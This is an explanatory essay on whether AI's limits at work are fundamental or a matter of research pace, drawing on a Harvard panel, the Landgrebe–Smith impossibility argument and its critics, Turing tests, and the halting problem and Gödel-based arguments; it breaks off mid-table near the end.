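# Are the limits on what AI can do at work fundamental, or only a matter of scientific and engineering pace?

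## What makes a limit fundamental, and what makes it a matter of time?

Since artificial intelligence (AI) got its name in 1955, machines have taken over some human work and failed at a good deal more. Forecasters disagree about what the failures mean. Some think logic, computation or nature makes certain work impossible for machines, while others think the necessary discoveries have not been made yet and the engineering has not been done. A machine's failure at a particular task can be consistent with both views.

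On September 14, 2026, two philosophers who work for AI companies took up the question at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. The organisers had put it in its strongest form in their announcement, Harvard's *What Rough Beast…?* (2026): are there capacities that machines can never attain, even in principle? Ken Archer, a product leader in responsible AI at Microsoft, told the audience that he was "p-zero on artificial general intelligence", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He meant that he gives it a probability of zero. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is loosely a machine with the breadth of human ability. Jackson Kernion, who leads the human feedback program at the AI company Anthropic, saw the difference between people and machines as one of experience rather than ability.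 Language models, he argued, lack the continuity of experience that people bring to every interaction. (A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions, reason and use tools.)

Archer gave a historical reason, comparing forecasts of machine superintelligence to the confidence of several physicists in the 1700s who believed their field was nearly finished. That is a fair reason to distrust an early date but an odd one for a probability of zero, since those physicists underrated how much remained to discover.

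A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, had taken a more cautious position in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025). It found that significant further advances were highly likely but that experts did not agree on their details or timing, and it recommended wide error bands and planning for a range of outcomes. The committee judged it unlikely that AI would outcompete people across nearly all domains "in the near future", which leaves open whether it could do so later. Much of the report's account of the technology describes the models of 2023, so its list of what AI gets wrong is dated, but its point about timing depends much less on which models were current.

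### Tasks and jobs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hard to argue about because people disagree on whether it already exists. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reported that four researchers, two of them philosophers, argued in *Nature* that today's systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. So the term can refer to something that already exists or to something that could never exist. Even careful definitions differ. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses AGI for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

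It helps to consider tasks rather than whole jobs. A *task* is a piece of work with a result that someone can judge, such as a translated contract, a packed box or a passenger delivered to the right address. A *job* is a bundle of tasks. The National Academies committee pointed out that accounting, payroll and tax software took over many tasks after 1990, yet US employment in those services doubled from 0.6 million to 1.2 million by 2024. It also warned against concluding that a model could practise law because it passed the law school admission test, since a successful lawyer has many skills that the test doesn't measure.

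Judging work by its results also makes part of the Harvard dispute irrelevant. Kernion may be right that models lack continuous experience, and Archer may be right that they do not reason about ethics "the way we do", but these differences limit what a machine can do at work only if they affect the results.

### Three kinds of limit

A *limit in principle* is one that no machine could pass, whatever anyone discovers or builds. Suppose a software company wants a testing tool that correctly reports whether any given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this, so faster chips and better training won't help. The company can only change the task, for example by accepting a tool that answers for most of the programs its staff write and reports "unknown" for the rest.

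Limits of this sort certainly exist, but a limit matters for a given task only if it is lower than the performance the task requires. Anyone who asserts a limit therefore has to show where it is as well as that it exists. Genewein and colleagues separate the question of how smart machines can get in principle from the question of how quickly they will get there. On the first, they describe an idealised agent called AIXI, which by definition achieves the highest possible average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real systems can only approximate it. Its performance is a true ceiling, but one far above any human worker's. They also think it unlikely that AI will level off at or near human intelligence.

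A *limit of a method* applies to one way of building AI, and a different method, or an addition to the same one, might overcome it. For example, programmers found it extremely difficult to write rules by hand for naming the animals in photographs, because nobody can spell out what makes a shape a dog. Machine learning made the task fairly easy. Developers show a program many photographs labeled with the right names, and it adjusts itself until its answers match. On ImageNet, a large standard collection of test images, the error rate of the best systems fell from 28 percent in 2010 to under 8 percent in 2014, according to the National Academies' *Information Technology and the U.S. Workforce* (2017). By the end of 2015, several systems had reached about 4 percent, roughly the human level.

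Adding a component to a model is sometimes enough to overcome a limit, but it can also shift the difficulty elsewhere. Early language models made mistakes when they multiplied large numbers, so developers connected them to a calculator. The National Academies committee observed that this removes the arithmetic errors if the model calls the calculator correctly, which was itself a surprisingly hard problem at the time.

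A *limit of pace* is a gap that known or expected kinds of research and engineering would close, at an uncertain date. The committee's account of driving fits this description. It wrote that fully automated driving "in arbitrary environments" had stayed out of reach because of the broad variety of rare cases, such as a ladder lying in the road or a construction site that hides oncoming traffic. Together, these cases determine how reliable the car is. Nothing in the account implies that a machine could never handle them, but engineers have to work through a very large number, and part of the difficulty is that nobody has a complete list.

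What separates the three is the answer to one question: what would have to change for the limit to go away? For a limit in principle, the answer is the task itself, or else logic or the laws of nature. For a limit of a method it is the way engineers build the machine, and for a limit of pace it is the amount of research and engineering already done. (Some work also stays with people for reasons that have little to do with the machine's ability, as when a law requires a human signature.)

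This question helps to test claims that sound absolute. Peter Denning, a computer scientist, argues that machines cannot acquire much of human skill because it is tacit, meaning that people cannot put it into words. One of his examples, as SciTechDaily's *Why AI May Never Reach Human Intelligence* recounts, is Cyc, a project that spent 40 years assembling a database of common-sense facts. It reached 25 million entries without producing the background of common sense that an expert has. Cyc is strong evidence that writing common sense down by hand does not work. But recognising a dog is tacit knowledge too, and machines learned to do it from examples without anyone putting the skill into words. Denning also says that we "do not know how to encode" skilled performance, which could describe any of the three limits. His argument establishes a limit in principle only if no kind of learning could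 ever supply what the words leave out.

The distinction between needing a new method and needing more time is less clear, because inventing methods is an expected part of research. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) is a typical case.

The paper lists three gaps in current AI: weak interaction with the physical world, brittle learning, and heavy use of energy and data. It argues that more of the same approach is unlikely to close them and proposes principles from neuroscience that might. The limits it describes are therefore limits of the current method, and anyone who expects the proposed principles to work can see closing the gaps as a matter of time.

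### How the wording changes the claim

Many disputes about AI at work turn on a few words that speakers leave out.

Solving every instance of a problem can be completely different from solving most instances, as the testing tool shows. The difference also matters when judging a system's ability from its results. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even very capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such errors do not by themselves disprove general ability. Excellent performance on one type of task does not prove broad ability either.

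A machine can do a task as well as a competent worker without doing it perfectly. In October 2016 Microsoft reported that its speech recognition system got 5.9 percent of words wrong on a standard test of recorded conversation, about one in 17, which equalled the human result. It was still true that machines could not transcribe this speech perfectly, even though they could now do it as well as people.

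People also treat a limit on one kind of machine as a limit on every kind. In Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI*, Archer and a professor at Linköping University give the fuller argument behind his scepticism. They argue that language models learn how words relate to one another in human writing, whereas the world continually corrects a person's beliefs. They conclude that models do well on familiar patterns but fail when they must combine concepts in new ways, which they call "not simply an engineering limitation but a structural boundary". The argument extends to systems that combine language with images, but it does not obviously extend to a machine that acts in the world and learns from its mistakes there. Even if every step holds, the argument covers only one kind of machine, so it does not justify a probability of zero for AGI, which is a claim about all kinds.

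The essay's claim about new combinations also needs to specify how often models fail. A few successes wouldn't refute the claim that models combine ideas less reliably than people do, but a single success would refute the claim that they never produce anything really new. As a possible example of such a success, Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time.

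Saying that AI will never do a task is different from saying that it won't do it by 2035, but even careful writers call things impossible when they merely haven't been done yet. The 2017 National Academies report, discussing systems that could recognize hundreds of different objects in images, said this had been "impossible" ten years earlier, meaning that nobody had yet known how to do it.

"AI cannot drive" leaves all of these choices open. Here are four precise claims that a speaker might have in mind:

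- No car today carries the public with nobody at the wheel, even within a stated area and stated conditions. This is false. In August 2023 California's regulator allowed two companies, Waymo and Cruise, to run driverless taxis around the clock throughout San Francisco.
- No car today can drive itself everywhere, and in all the conditions, that a competent human driver can manage. This was true when the National Academies committee described the field, and a taxi service in one city does not refute it.
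- No car will be able to do that by the end of 2035. This is a forecast, and the sensible reply to it is a probability.
- No machine, at any date, could do that. This is true only if there is a limit in principle somewhere in driving.

If no machine could ever drive everywhere, then no car does so today and none will by 2035. The reverse does not follow, though people often treat a car that got stuck last week as proof of a permanent barrier. Optimists make a similar mistake when they treat a service in one city as proof that the rest will soon follow.

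Expert forecasts also depend on wording. Sarma and colleagues discuss a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116, 69 years later. Framing the same target differently can shift the answers by another 10 to 15 years.

### "Never" as a share of a forecast

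Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a prediction of when a capability will arrive. The best timelines give probabilities for a range of dates, and they should also include a probability for "never". For a single well-defined capability, these probabilities must add up to 100 percent. Someone who believes in a limit in principle puts probability on "never", while someone who believes in a limit of pace spreads it over the dates, perhaps very late ones. Someone who believes in a limit of a method will usually move probability to later dates, to allow time for a replacement.

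Two invented forecasters show why the share matters:

| | By end of 2035 | 2036–2050 | After 2050 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 30% | 35% | 30% | 5% |
| Forecaster B | 30% | 5% | 5% | 60% |

A and B agree exactly about 2035, and both would say "probably not". But A's median date falls between 2036 and 2050, while B has no median date because B gives the capability only a 40 percent chance of ever arriving. A survey that requires a date and has no "never" option will misreport B's view.

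The table also shows how much a delay should change each forecast. If the capability has not arrived by the end of 2035, both forecasters strike out the first column and rescale the rest. A's "never" rises from 5 percent to about 7 percent (5/70), then to about 14 percent (5/35) if 2050 also passes without success. B's rises from 60 percent to 86 and then 92. A delay is therefore some evidence for a ceiling, but only weak evidence for someone who, like A, began with a wide spread of dates.

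A forecaster can think the limits of one method are fundamental and still expect other methods to overcome them in time. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, argues that language models that generate text one piece at a time are fundamentally incapable of human-level intelligence, and he has proposed a different design. Sarma and colleagues record that in 2024 he also said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates.

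Archer's zero puts everything in the last column. If it is meant literally, no evidence could change it, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. By contrast, someone who gives AGI a 1 percent chance should move to roughly even odds after seeing a result that is 100 times more likely if AGI is possible than if it is not. Archer was speaking on a panel and perhaps meant only "too unlikely to plan for". But anyone who means exactly zero needs an argument that rules out every machine, like the one Turing had for the testing tool.

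## Does the fact that people do the work show that machines could?

The usual argument against a limit in principle starts from the people who already do the work. Suppose a woman handles car insurance claims. She reads the garage's bill and the customer's account of the accident, phones the customer if something looks odd, and decides how much to pay. The argument that a machine could do the same goes like this:

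1. People do the task.
2. People are physical systems.
3. Whatever a physical system does, some machine could match closely enough for the task.
4. So there is no limit in principle on machines doing the task.

The first premise is obviously true, but it limits the conclusion to work that people already do, at the standard they already reach. Claims handlers miss some frauds, so the argument gives no reason to expect a machine to catch them all. The second premise would be false if human judgement depended on an immaterial soul. Anyone who believes it does can reject the argument on that ground, but its most determined recent critics do not, because they are strict materialists.

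Most of the dispute is about the third premise, the matching premise, and a lot depends on what counts as a machine. In the widest sense, a machine is any device that people could build, out of any material. Rapaport (2023) points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that even John Searle, the philosopher best known for denying that computers understand language, counted human bodies and brains as machines. In this sense, every worker is proof that some arrangement of matter can do the work, and a sceptic has to explain why people could never build another. In the narrow sense, a machine is a digital computer, perhaps with cameras and robot arms, and the premise needs more support, which its defenders usually look for in three ideas from the theory of computation.

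### What the theory of computation adds

In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple imaginary computer, the Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed list of instructions. The Church–Turing thesis, which he and Alonzo Church arrived at independently that year, is that such a machine can compute anything a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure with unlimited time and paper. The thesis applies to the claims handler's sums when she adds up the garage's bill, but it applies to her hunch that the customer is lying only if her brain arrives at hunches by a process that a procedure could reproduce, which the sceptic doubts.

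In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a much stronger, physical version. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) describe it fairly in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, although they reject how others use it. Deutsch's principle is that a universal computer, working by finite means, could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He showed that Turing machines cannot do this for quantum systems in his strict sense, so he described a quantum computer that could. If the principle is true and a brain is a finite physical system, then a quantum computer could simulate a brain to any desired precision. The matching premise needs less than that, since a task only requires a result that is close enough. But the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. It also concerns only what a computer could do once somebody had supplied the right equations and the brain's starting state.

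The universal approximation theorems do have proofs. George Cybenko published one in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published another the same year. Take any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and choose any margin of error ε, however small. Then there is a neural network *g* with a single layer of internal units such that

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every input x in the range, where g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b).

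Here *A*, *b* and *C* are arrays of adjustable numbers, and σ is a fixed, suitably curved function. If the handler's payments were a fixed, continuous function of the figures in the file, some network would reproduce them to the penny.

As Landgrebe and Smith observe, the theorem does not show that training on a limited set of examples would find that network. It also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate and that new cases stay within the original range. Nor is this ability to approximate functions special to neural networks. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials, the sums of powers taught in school algebra, can approximate any continuous function in the same way, so having this ability does not show that a method can do insurance work.

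None of this proves the matching premise for digital computers. Deutsch's principle comes closest, but it is a conjecture. The main reason to believe the premise is that no one has identified anything in a brain that affects the results of work and that a built device could not have or imitate.

### The objection that nobody could obtain the model

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, have argued for years that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Saba (2022), reviewing their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, called their argument "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". In an October 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith restate the argument and reply to the two main lines of criticism, one from theory and one from benchmark scores.

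Landgrebe and Smith accept that people are entirely physical, but they argue that a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone has an adequate model of that system, because computers run algorithms and algorithms apply mathematical models. The brain, they argue, is a complex system in a technical sense. It draws energy from outside, its parts and their interactions change, its behaviour depends on context, and there is no fixed list of the states it can be in. The weather is also a complex system, and in an earlier paper, *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compared any computer version of the mind to a weather forecast, which imitates only part of the actual weather.

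They can therefore reply to Deutsch that simulating a brain would require the equations and exact starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and for the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody could measure all that. Even a perfect simulation of one brain would show only one way a life in an open world could go.

They do not say that the brain's workings would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. This concession leaves open the possibility that a program for handling claims exists, in the sense that a huge prime number exists before anyone has written it down. They argue that people could never find the program, even with the help of computers. Since training regularly finds programs that no one could write by hand, they need a reason why it must fail as well. Their reason is that intelligence and its surroundings are *non-ergodic*.

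### A gamble with two averages

A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, rolling one die 6,000 times will give an average close to 3.5, and so will rolling 6,000 dice once. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ, or the average for a single case never settles.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player bets everything on a coin toss, again and again. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor per round is

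½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

which looks like growth of 5 percent a round. But over a long run, a typical player gets about as many heads as tails. One of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so her typical factor per round is √0.9, or about 0.949. She loses about 5 percent a round.

Two rounds show how both can be true. A player who starts with $100 ends with $225, $90, $90 or $36, all equally likely. The average is $110.25, yet three of the four outcomes are losses. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible players is about $13,150, while the typical player has 52 cents left. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few very lucky ones account for nearly all of the average.

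Training an AI model also relies on an average. Developers adjust the model until its average error on a set of examples is small, and they treat that figure as an estimate of its error on future cases. This is sound if future cases have the same distribution as the examples, meaning the same kinds of case turn up in the same proportions. A model trained on car insurance claims from 2015 will have to handle new kinds of car, new repair methods and new frauds. Landgrebe and Smith hold that people and their surroundings always produce changes like these, so no sample of past behaviour is adequate and a low training error guarantees nothing about later performance.

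This conclusion needs more than non-ergodicity, because the gamble shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to learn about. The player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the coin's odds never change, so a program could learn them from a record of past tosses and work out a better way to play. If the player stakes only a quarter of her wealth each round, heads multiplies the total by 1.125 and tails by 0.9, and her typical wealth grows by about 0.6 percent a round.

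Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not apply to real complex systems, which lack such steady regularities. They may be right, but their argument then depends on how much the world changes, how fast, and in what respects. For example, new cars keep appearing in the claims files, but metal still bends the same way in a collision.

### Does the machine need a model of the worker?

Their argument also assumes that a machine has to reproduce the system that produces the work. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, distinguishes between simulating a person's behaviour and emulating it. A machine *simulates* the behaviour if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs by any means, and *emulates* it if it goes through the same internal steps. Only emulation requires a detailed model of the brain, and Rapaport thinks that most AI researchers aim at simulation.

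Even simulating one particular person is more than an employer needs. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, points out that perhaps nobody can build a model that predicts to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but people can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. When a claims handler retires, the company does not look for someone who would have made each of her decisions, since even two good handlers will disagree about some files. It wants decisions within the range it accepts from competent staff, and a machine could make those without copying anyone.

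Conversation provides a test of Landgrebe and Smith's argument, because they applied it to conversation in detail in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They listed three "insurmountable hurdles" to training a machine that converses convincingly. They argued that human dialogue fits no known type of mathematical model, that it varies too much for anyone ever to collect enough data, and that much of what speakers mean never appears in their words, so the words alone cannot teach a machine to interpret them. They predicted that most people would quickly sense that a machine was not normal.

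Developers have since trained language models on huge amounts of text without modeling any speaker's brain. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then decide which was the person. Participants judged GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, to be the person 73 percent of the time. But when Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) removed the time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, only one participant mistook the language model for the human.

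*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that also had no time limit. It consisted of 36 games in Finnish, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes, with ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that judges would beat chance, partly because models see relatively little Finnish in training and partly because everyday Finnish differs markedly from formal Finnish. In their final verdicts, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 mistook the machine for the human and 3 were undecided. Many judges took slang and loose grammar as signs of a person, and judges did worse than chance when they relied on these cues. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart, and the typical judge asked only about five questions. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the prediction that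 people would quickly notice.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that an hour of typed chat draws only on the regular part of conversation. In the 2026 essay, they describe language models as partial models that are good at regular features such as syntax. The 2019 paper was about spoken dialogue in its full generality. In it, they allowed that machines might master conversation in very restricted settings, and they dismissed Turing's own test as a criterion for general intelligence.

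This answer is consistent, but it concedes a lot. If a partial model can be enough for an hour of open conversation, it can presumably be enough for many tasks at work, and their argument gives us no way to tell which. The argument might still count against a machine that can do everything a person can, but a company that wants its claims settled needs a much less capable machine.

### People learn from a limited past too

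Claims handlers live in the same changing world as the machines. They also learn from a limited number of past cases, and no theorem guarantees that they will handle the next one well. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, turns this into a dilemma about what it means for people to cope with complex systems. If coping means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the weather or the stock market, then people don't cope. They pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella because they can't reliably predict the weather, and most investors fail to beat the market. If coping means getting by with rules of thumb, then Landgrebe and Smith have given no reason why a computer could not do the same.

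Landgrebe and Smith would deny that people merely get by. They maintain that the human brain can respond adequately to a new situation without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. People do sometimes manage this, as when a claims handler correctly settles a kind of claim that nobody in her office has seen before. But if the handler is a physical system, some physical process produced her good response from limited past experience, so limited experience can be enough. Landgrebe and Smith's remaining claim is that this process can never run on a computer, which they support by saying that nobody has the mathematics to describe the process.

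Rapaport argues that this confuses two meanings of "cannot": that no known mathematics can model a complex system adequately, and that no mathematics ever could. Turing's result is of the second kind, because he derived a contradiction from the assumption that a general procedure exists for identifying programs that never stop. Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof. By Rapaport's account, their book relies partly on the authority of leading physicists who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics impossible. He replies that people could have said much the same about physics before the invention of calculus. The 2026 essay says only that its authors do not think the human mind is capable of creating the mathematics. They might be right, but this is a forecast about discovery, so it belongs in a timeline with a probability attached.

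They also move too quickly from "no guarantee" to "impossible". In a passage Rapaport quotes, they demand that self-driving cars have "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof". No human driver is that reliable, and Rapaport thinks the better measure is whether serious accidents become fewer. Approximate models are often good enough even where exact ones are unavailable. For example, there is no general formula for the paths of three or more bodies that attract one another, but Simon notes that NASA hit an asteroid 160 metres wide, seven million miles away, and changed its course.

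Landgrebe and Smith would probably reply that planets are easy cases and that, in a truly complex system, a small error grows exponentially until the model is useless. That is true of a model that runs for a long time without new information. But forecasters restart from new measurements every day, and a claims handler who has misjudged a customer can phone back. A machine at work can also use new information to correct its errors. Errors that grow over weeks do much less harm when a system checks its results every hour, although they still matter when a mistake is irreversible.

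Part of their case still holds. Simon himself grants that there are limits in principle to how well anyone can model such systems. Models do often get worse when conditions change, and a developer who tests a model only on the kinds of case it learned from will overrate it. But if models get worse because they are trained once on a fixed set of examples, the limit lies in that method, and a machine that keeps learning might overcome it.

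Even Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion doesn't cover every machine in the wide sense. They allowed in their 2019 paper that something without human DNA or neurons could evolve to hold convincing conversations, if it had real intentions and could modify itself the way our ancestors' genes changed over some three million years. They deny that engineers could build such a thing, but not that it could exist.

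### Understanding and performance

Searle's older argument is instead about understanding. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols and copies out the ones the rules prescribe. His answers could have been written by a native speaker, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program only manipulates symbols by their shape.

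Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle was right, but this makes little difference to the question of work, because his story assumes that the answers are good. A company that hired the man in the room to answer letters in Chinese would get its letters answered. Landgrebe and Smith noticed this, and wrote that they were going a step further than Searle by denying that a computer could produce the conversation at all. If a lack of understanding did spoil the results, say when a question came up that the rulebook did not cover, that would be a failure of performance, which an employer could find by testing.

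John Lucas and Roger Penrose, by contrast, do claim a difference in performance. They use Gödel's theorem to argue that human mathematicians can establish truths that no computer could.

### Cost, method and date

Even if the argument from human workers is sound and there is no limit in principle, a machine that matched the claims handler could still be extremely expensive. Storing one byte for each of the 10²⁶ particles in Landgrebe and Smith's estimate would fill 100 trillion one-terabyte drives, before any simulation began. A useful machine could presumably ignore nearly all of that detail, but the argument does not show how much.

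The handler's existence also doesn't show how to build a machine that can do the work. It shows that evolution, followed by an upbringing and some years in an office, can produce a competent claims handler. It doesn't follow that engineers can produce one by training networks on text, or by any other approach they have tried so far.

When machines could do the work is a further question. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, list what someone has to believe to expect AGI soon: that non-biological intelligence is feasible, that people can recognise it, that past patterns of technological change are a good guide to the future, and that progress will remain exponential. The argument from human workers supports only the first of these beliefs. A person could accept every step of it and expect a machine claims handler next year, in the 2200s, or at a price no insurer would ever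 pay.

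## Do Gödel's and Turing's theorems put machines below human workers?

Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, Lucas and Penrose start from proven theorems, Turing's about computer programs and Gödel's about mathematical statements. Both theorems set limits in principle on what machines can do. The dispute is over whether those limits also apply to people, and whether it would matter at work if they didn't.

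### Why no tool can check every program

A software-testing tool that is right about every program would have to solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops, or *halts*, on that input. A payroll program that reads each employee's record and prints a payslip will halt unless a bug makes it repeat a loop forever.

To prove that no general method can do this, suppose that there is one and call it H. Then a programmer could use H to write a program Q, which takes the text of any program P as its input and does the following:

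1. Run H to find out whether P halts when its input is its own text.
2. If H's answer is yes, loop forever.
3. If H's answer is no, stop.

When Q runs on its own text, it loops forever if H's answer is that Q halts, and stops at once if H's answer is that Q never halts. H is wrong either way, so no method can always be right. The proof assumes only that H is a program, so it applies to a language model as much as to handwritten rules.

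*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) points out that Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with this result, contains neither the halting problem nor this proof, and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. He did prove that no method can determine whether a program will ever print a given symbol, which is an equivalent problem, so Hamkins and Nenu think he deserves qualified credit. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

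Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. So no general method can determine whether a program ever misuses its memory, or whether two programs always give the same results.

These theorems mostly affect people who check software. They rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they do not make any particular program impossible to check. A given program either halts or doesn't, so a machine that always prints "halts", or one that always prints "never halts", will be right about some programs by luck.

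### Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, is about formal systems. A *formal system* is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements, all explicit enough that a machine can check every step. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system that can do a modest amount of arithmetic, there are arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor disprove.

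For any such system F, he constructed a statement about numbers, G, that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, then G would be false, and F would have proved a falsehood. So if F proves only truths, it does not prove G, which makes G true. (A more careful version of the argument needs only the assumption that F is consistent.)

The two theorems are closely related. Suppose some formal system could prove every truth, and no falsehoods, about which programs halt and which don't. Then a machine could solve the halting problem for any program by listing the system's proofs until it reached one that settled whether that program halts. Since no machine can solve the halting problem, no such system exists.

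Gödel's theorem is only about what a particular system can prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* says it is a common misunderstanding that the theorem shows some truths are beyond all proof. If one system cannot prove a sentence G, another system that has G as an extra axiom proves it in one line. A machine can still check a proof that someone has written out in full, since that is mechanical by definition. The theorem does rule out a machine that could settle every question in arithmetic without ever making a mistake.

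### Can people see what a machine cannot prove?

The philosopher John Lucas thought that the theorem separates minds from machines. The argument of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, has four steps:

1. A machine applies definite rules to definite starting assumptions, so the arithmetic it can produce matches what some formal system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent, it cannot produce that system's Gödel statement as a truth.
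3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the statement is true.
4. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

Adding the missing statement to the machine does not help, because the improved machine corresponds to a new system with its own Gödel statement.

Roger Penrose, a physicist, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), using Turing's theorem, and revised it in 1994. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out the later version, which starts by assuming that some formal system captures all my mathematical reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, so I know the system is sound, even after I add to it the assumption that it captures my reasoning. I can then see that the enlarged system's Gödel statement is true. But the enlarged system also captures my reasoning, and it cannot prove that statement,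 which is a contradiction. Penrose concluded that no formal system captures human reasoning, and he looked for the explanation in quantum processes inside brain cells.

Turing (1950) had replied to this kind of argument 11 years before Lucas published his. He accepted that for any machine there are questions it must answer wrongly or not at all, but said that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limit. He added that people give wrong answers too often to feel very superior about a machine's mistake. He also said that beating one machine does not mean beating all machines at once, since another might answer the question.

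Lucas answered the last point by saying that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, so he needed only one difference for each machine proposed as a model of the mind. That is fair, but it does not answer Turing's point about proof. Gödel's theorem establishes only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To go further than the machine, a person has to know that F is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is highly implausible that people can always tell this, and there is wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail.

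People are no better able to be certain of their own consistency. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If a mathematician's reasoning followed a formal system, she could not prove by that reasoning alone that it was free of contradictions. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them. He also argued that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all, but that assumption could still be false.

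Mathematicians can also take a long time to notice a mistake. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Percy Heawood exposed the flaw only in 1890. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used this example against Penrose, who maintained that only truths mathematicians consider "unassailable" count. McDermott found that term too vague. Mathematicians presumably thought Kempe's proof was good enough, at least for a while.

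A person can even face a puzzle of the same form. In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas, Whiteley compared Lucas's argument to a "logical conjuring-trick". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a sentence of his: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true, but this hardly shows that they have a kind of mind that Lucas lacked.

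Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, for people as well as for machines. He believed the first but recognised that his theorems were compatible with both. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested that a person might be a machine without ever being able to find out which one.

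Even if Lucas were right, his argument would imply very little about what machines can do at work. He wrote that engineers could build a machine to simulate "any desired piece of mind-like behaviour", but that no single machine could simulate every piece. He also conceded that the questions on which machines fail are rather trivial. If engineers did build something so complex that it could answer its own Gödel question, Lucas would have called it a mind rather than a machine, but an employer could still use it.

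### Accurate, trusted and human-level

A newer argument avoids the claim that people can know their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider a person who instead assumes that the machine's answers are right. They define three properties that an AI system might have:

- It is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may answer "don't know" as often as necessary.
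- It is *trusted* if some group of people assume that it is accurate. Their reasons do not matter, and they could be mistaken.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to some instance of the task, the system has at least some chance of solving that instance too.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. The result holds for checking programs, planning a sequence of moves, and determining whether one point in a network can be reached from another.

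The proof for checking programs resembles the one for the halting problem. A program is *well-behaved* if it stops on every input. Let A be an AI checker that always finishes and returns "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". A program that Panigrahy and Sharan call `Gödel_program` uses standard techniques to obtain a copy of its own text, then runs A on that copy. If A returns "well-behaved", the program loops forever. Otherwise, it stops.

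| A's verdict on the program | What the program then does | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|
| "Well-behaved" | Loops forever | No |
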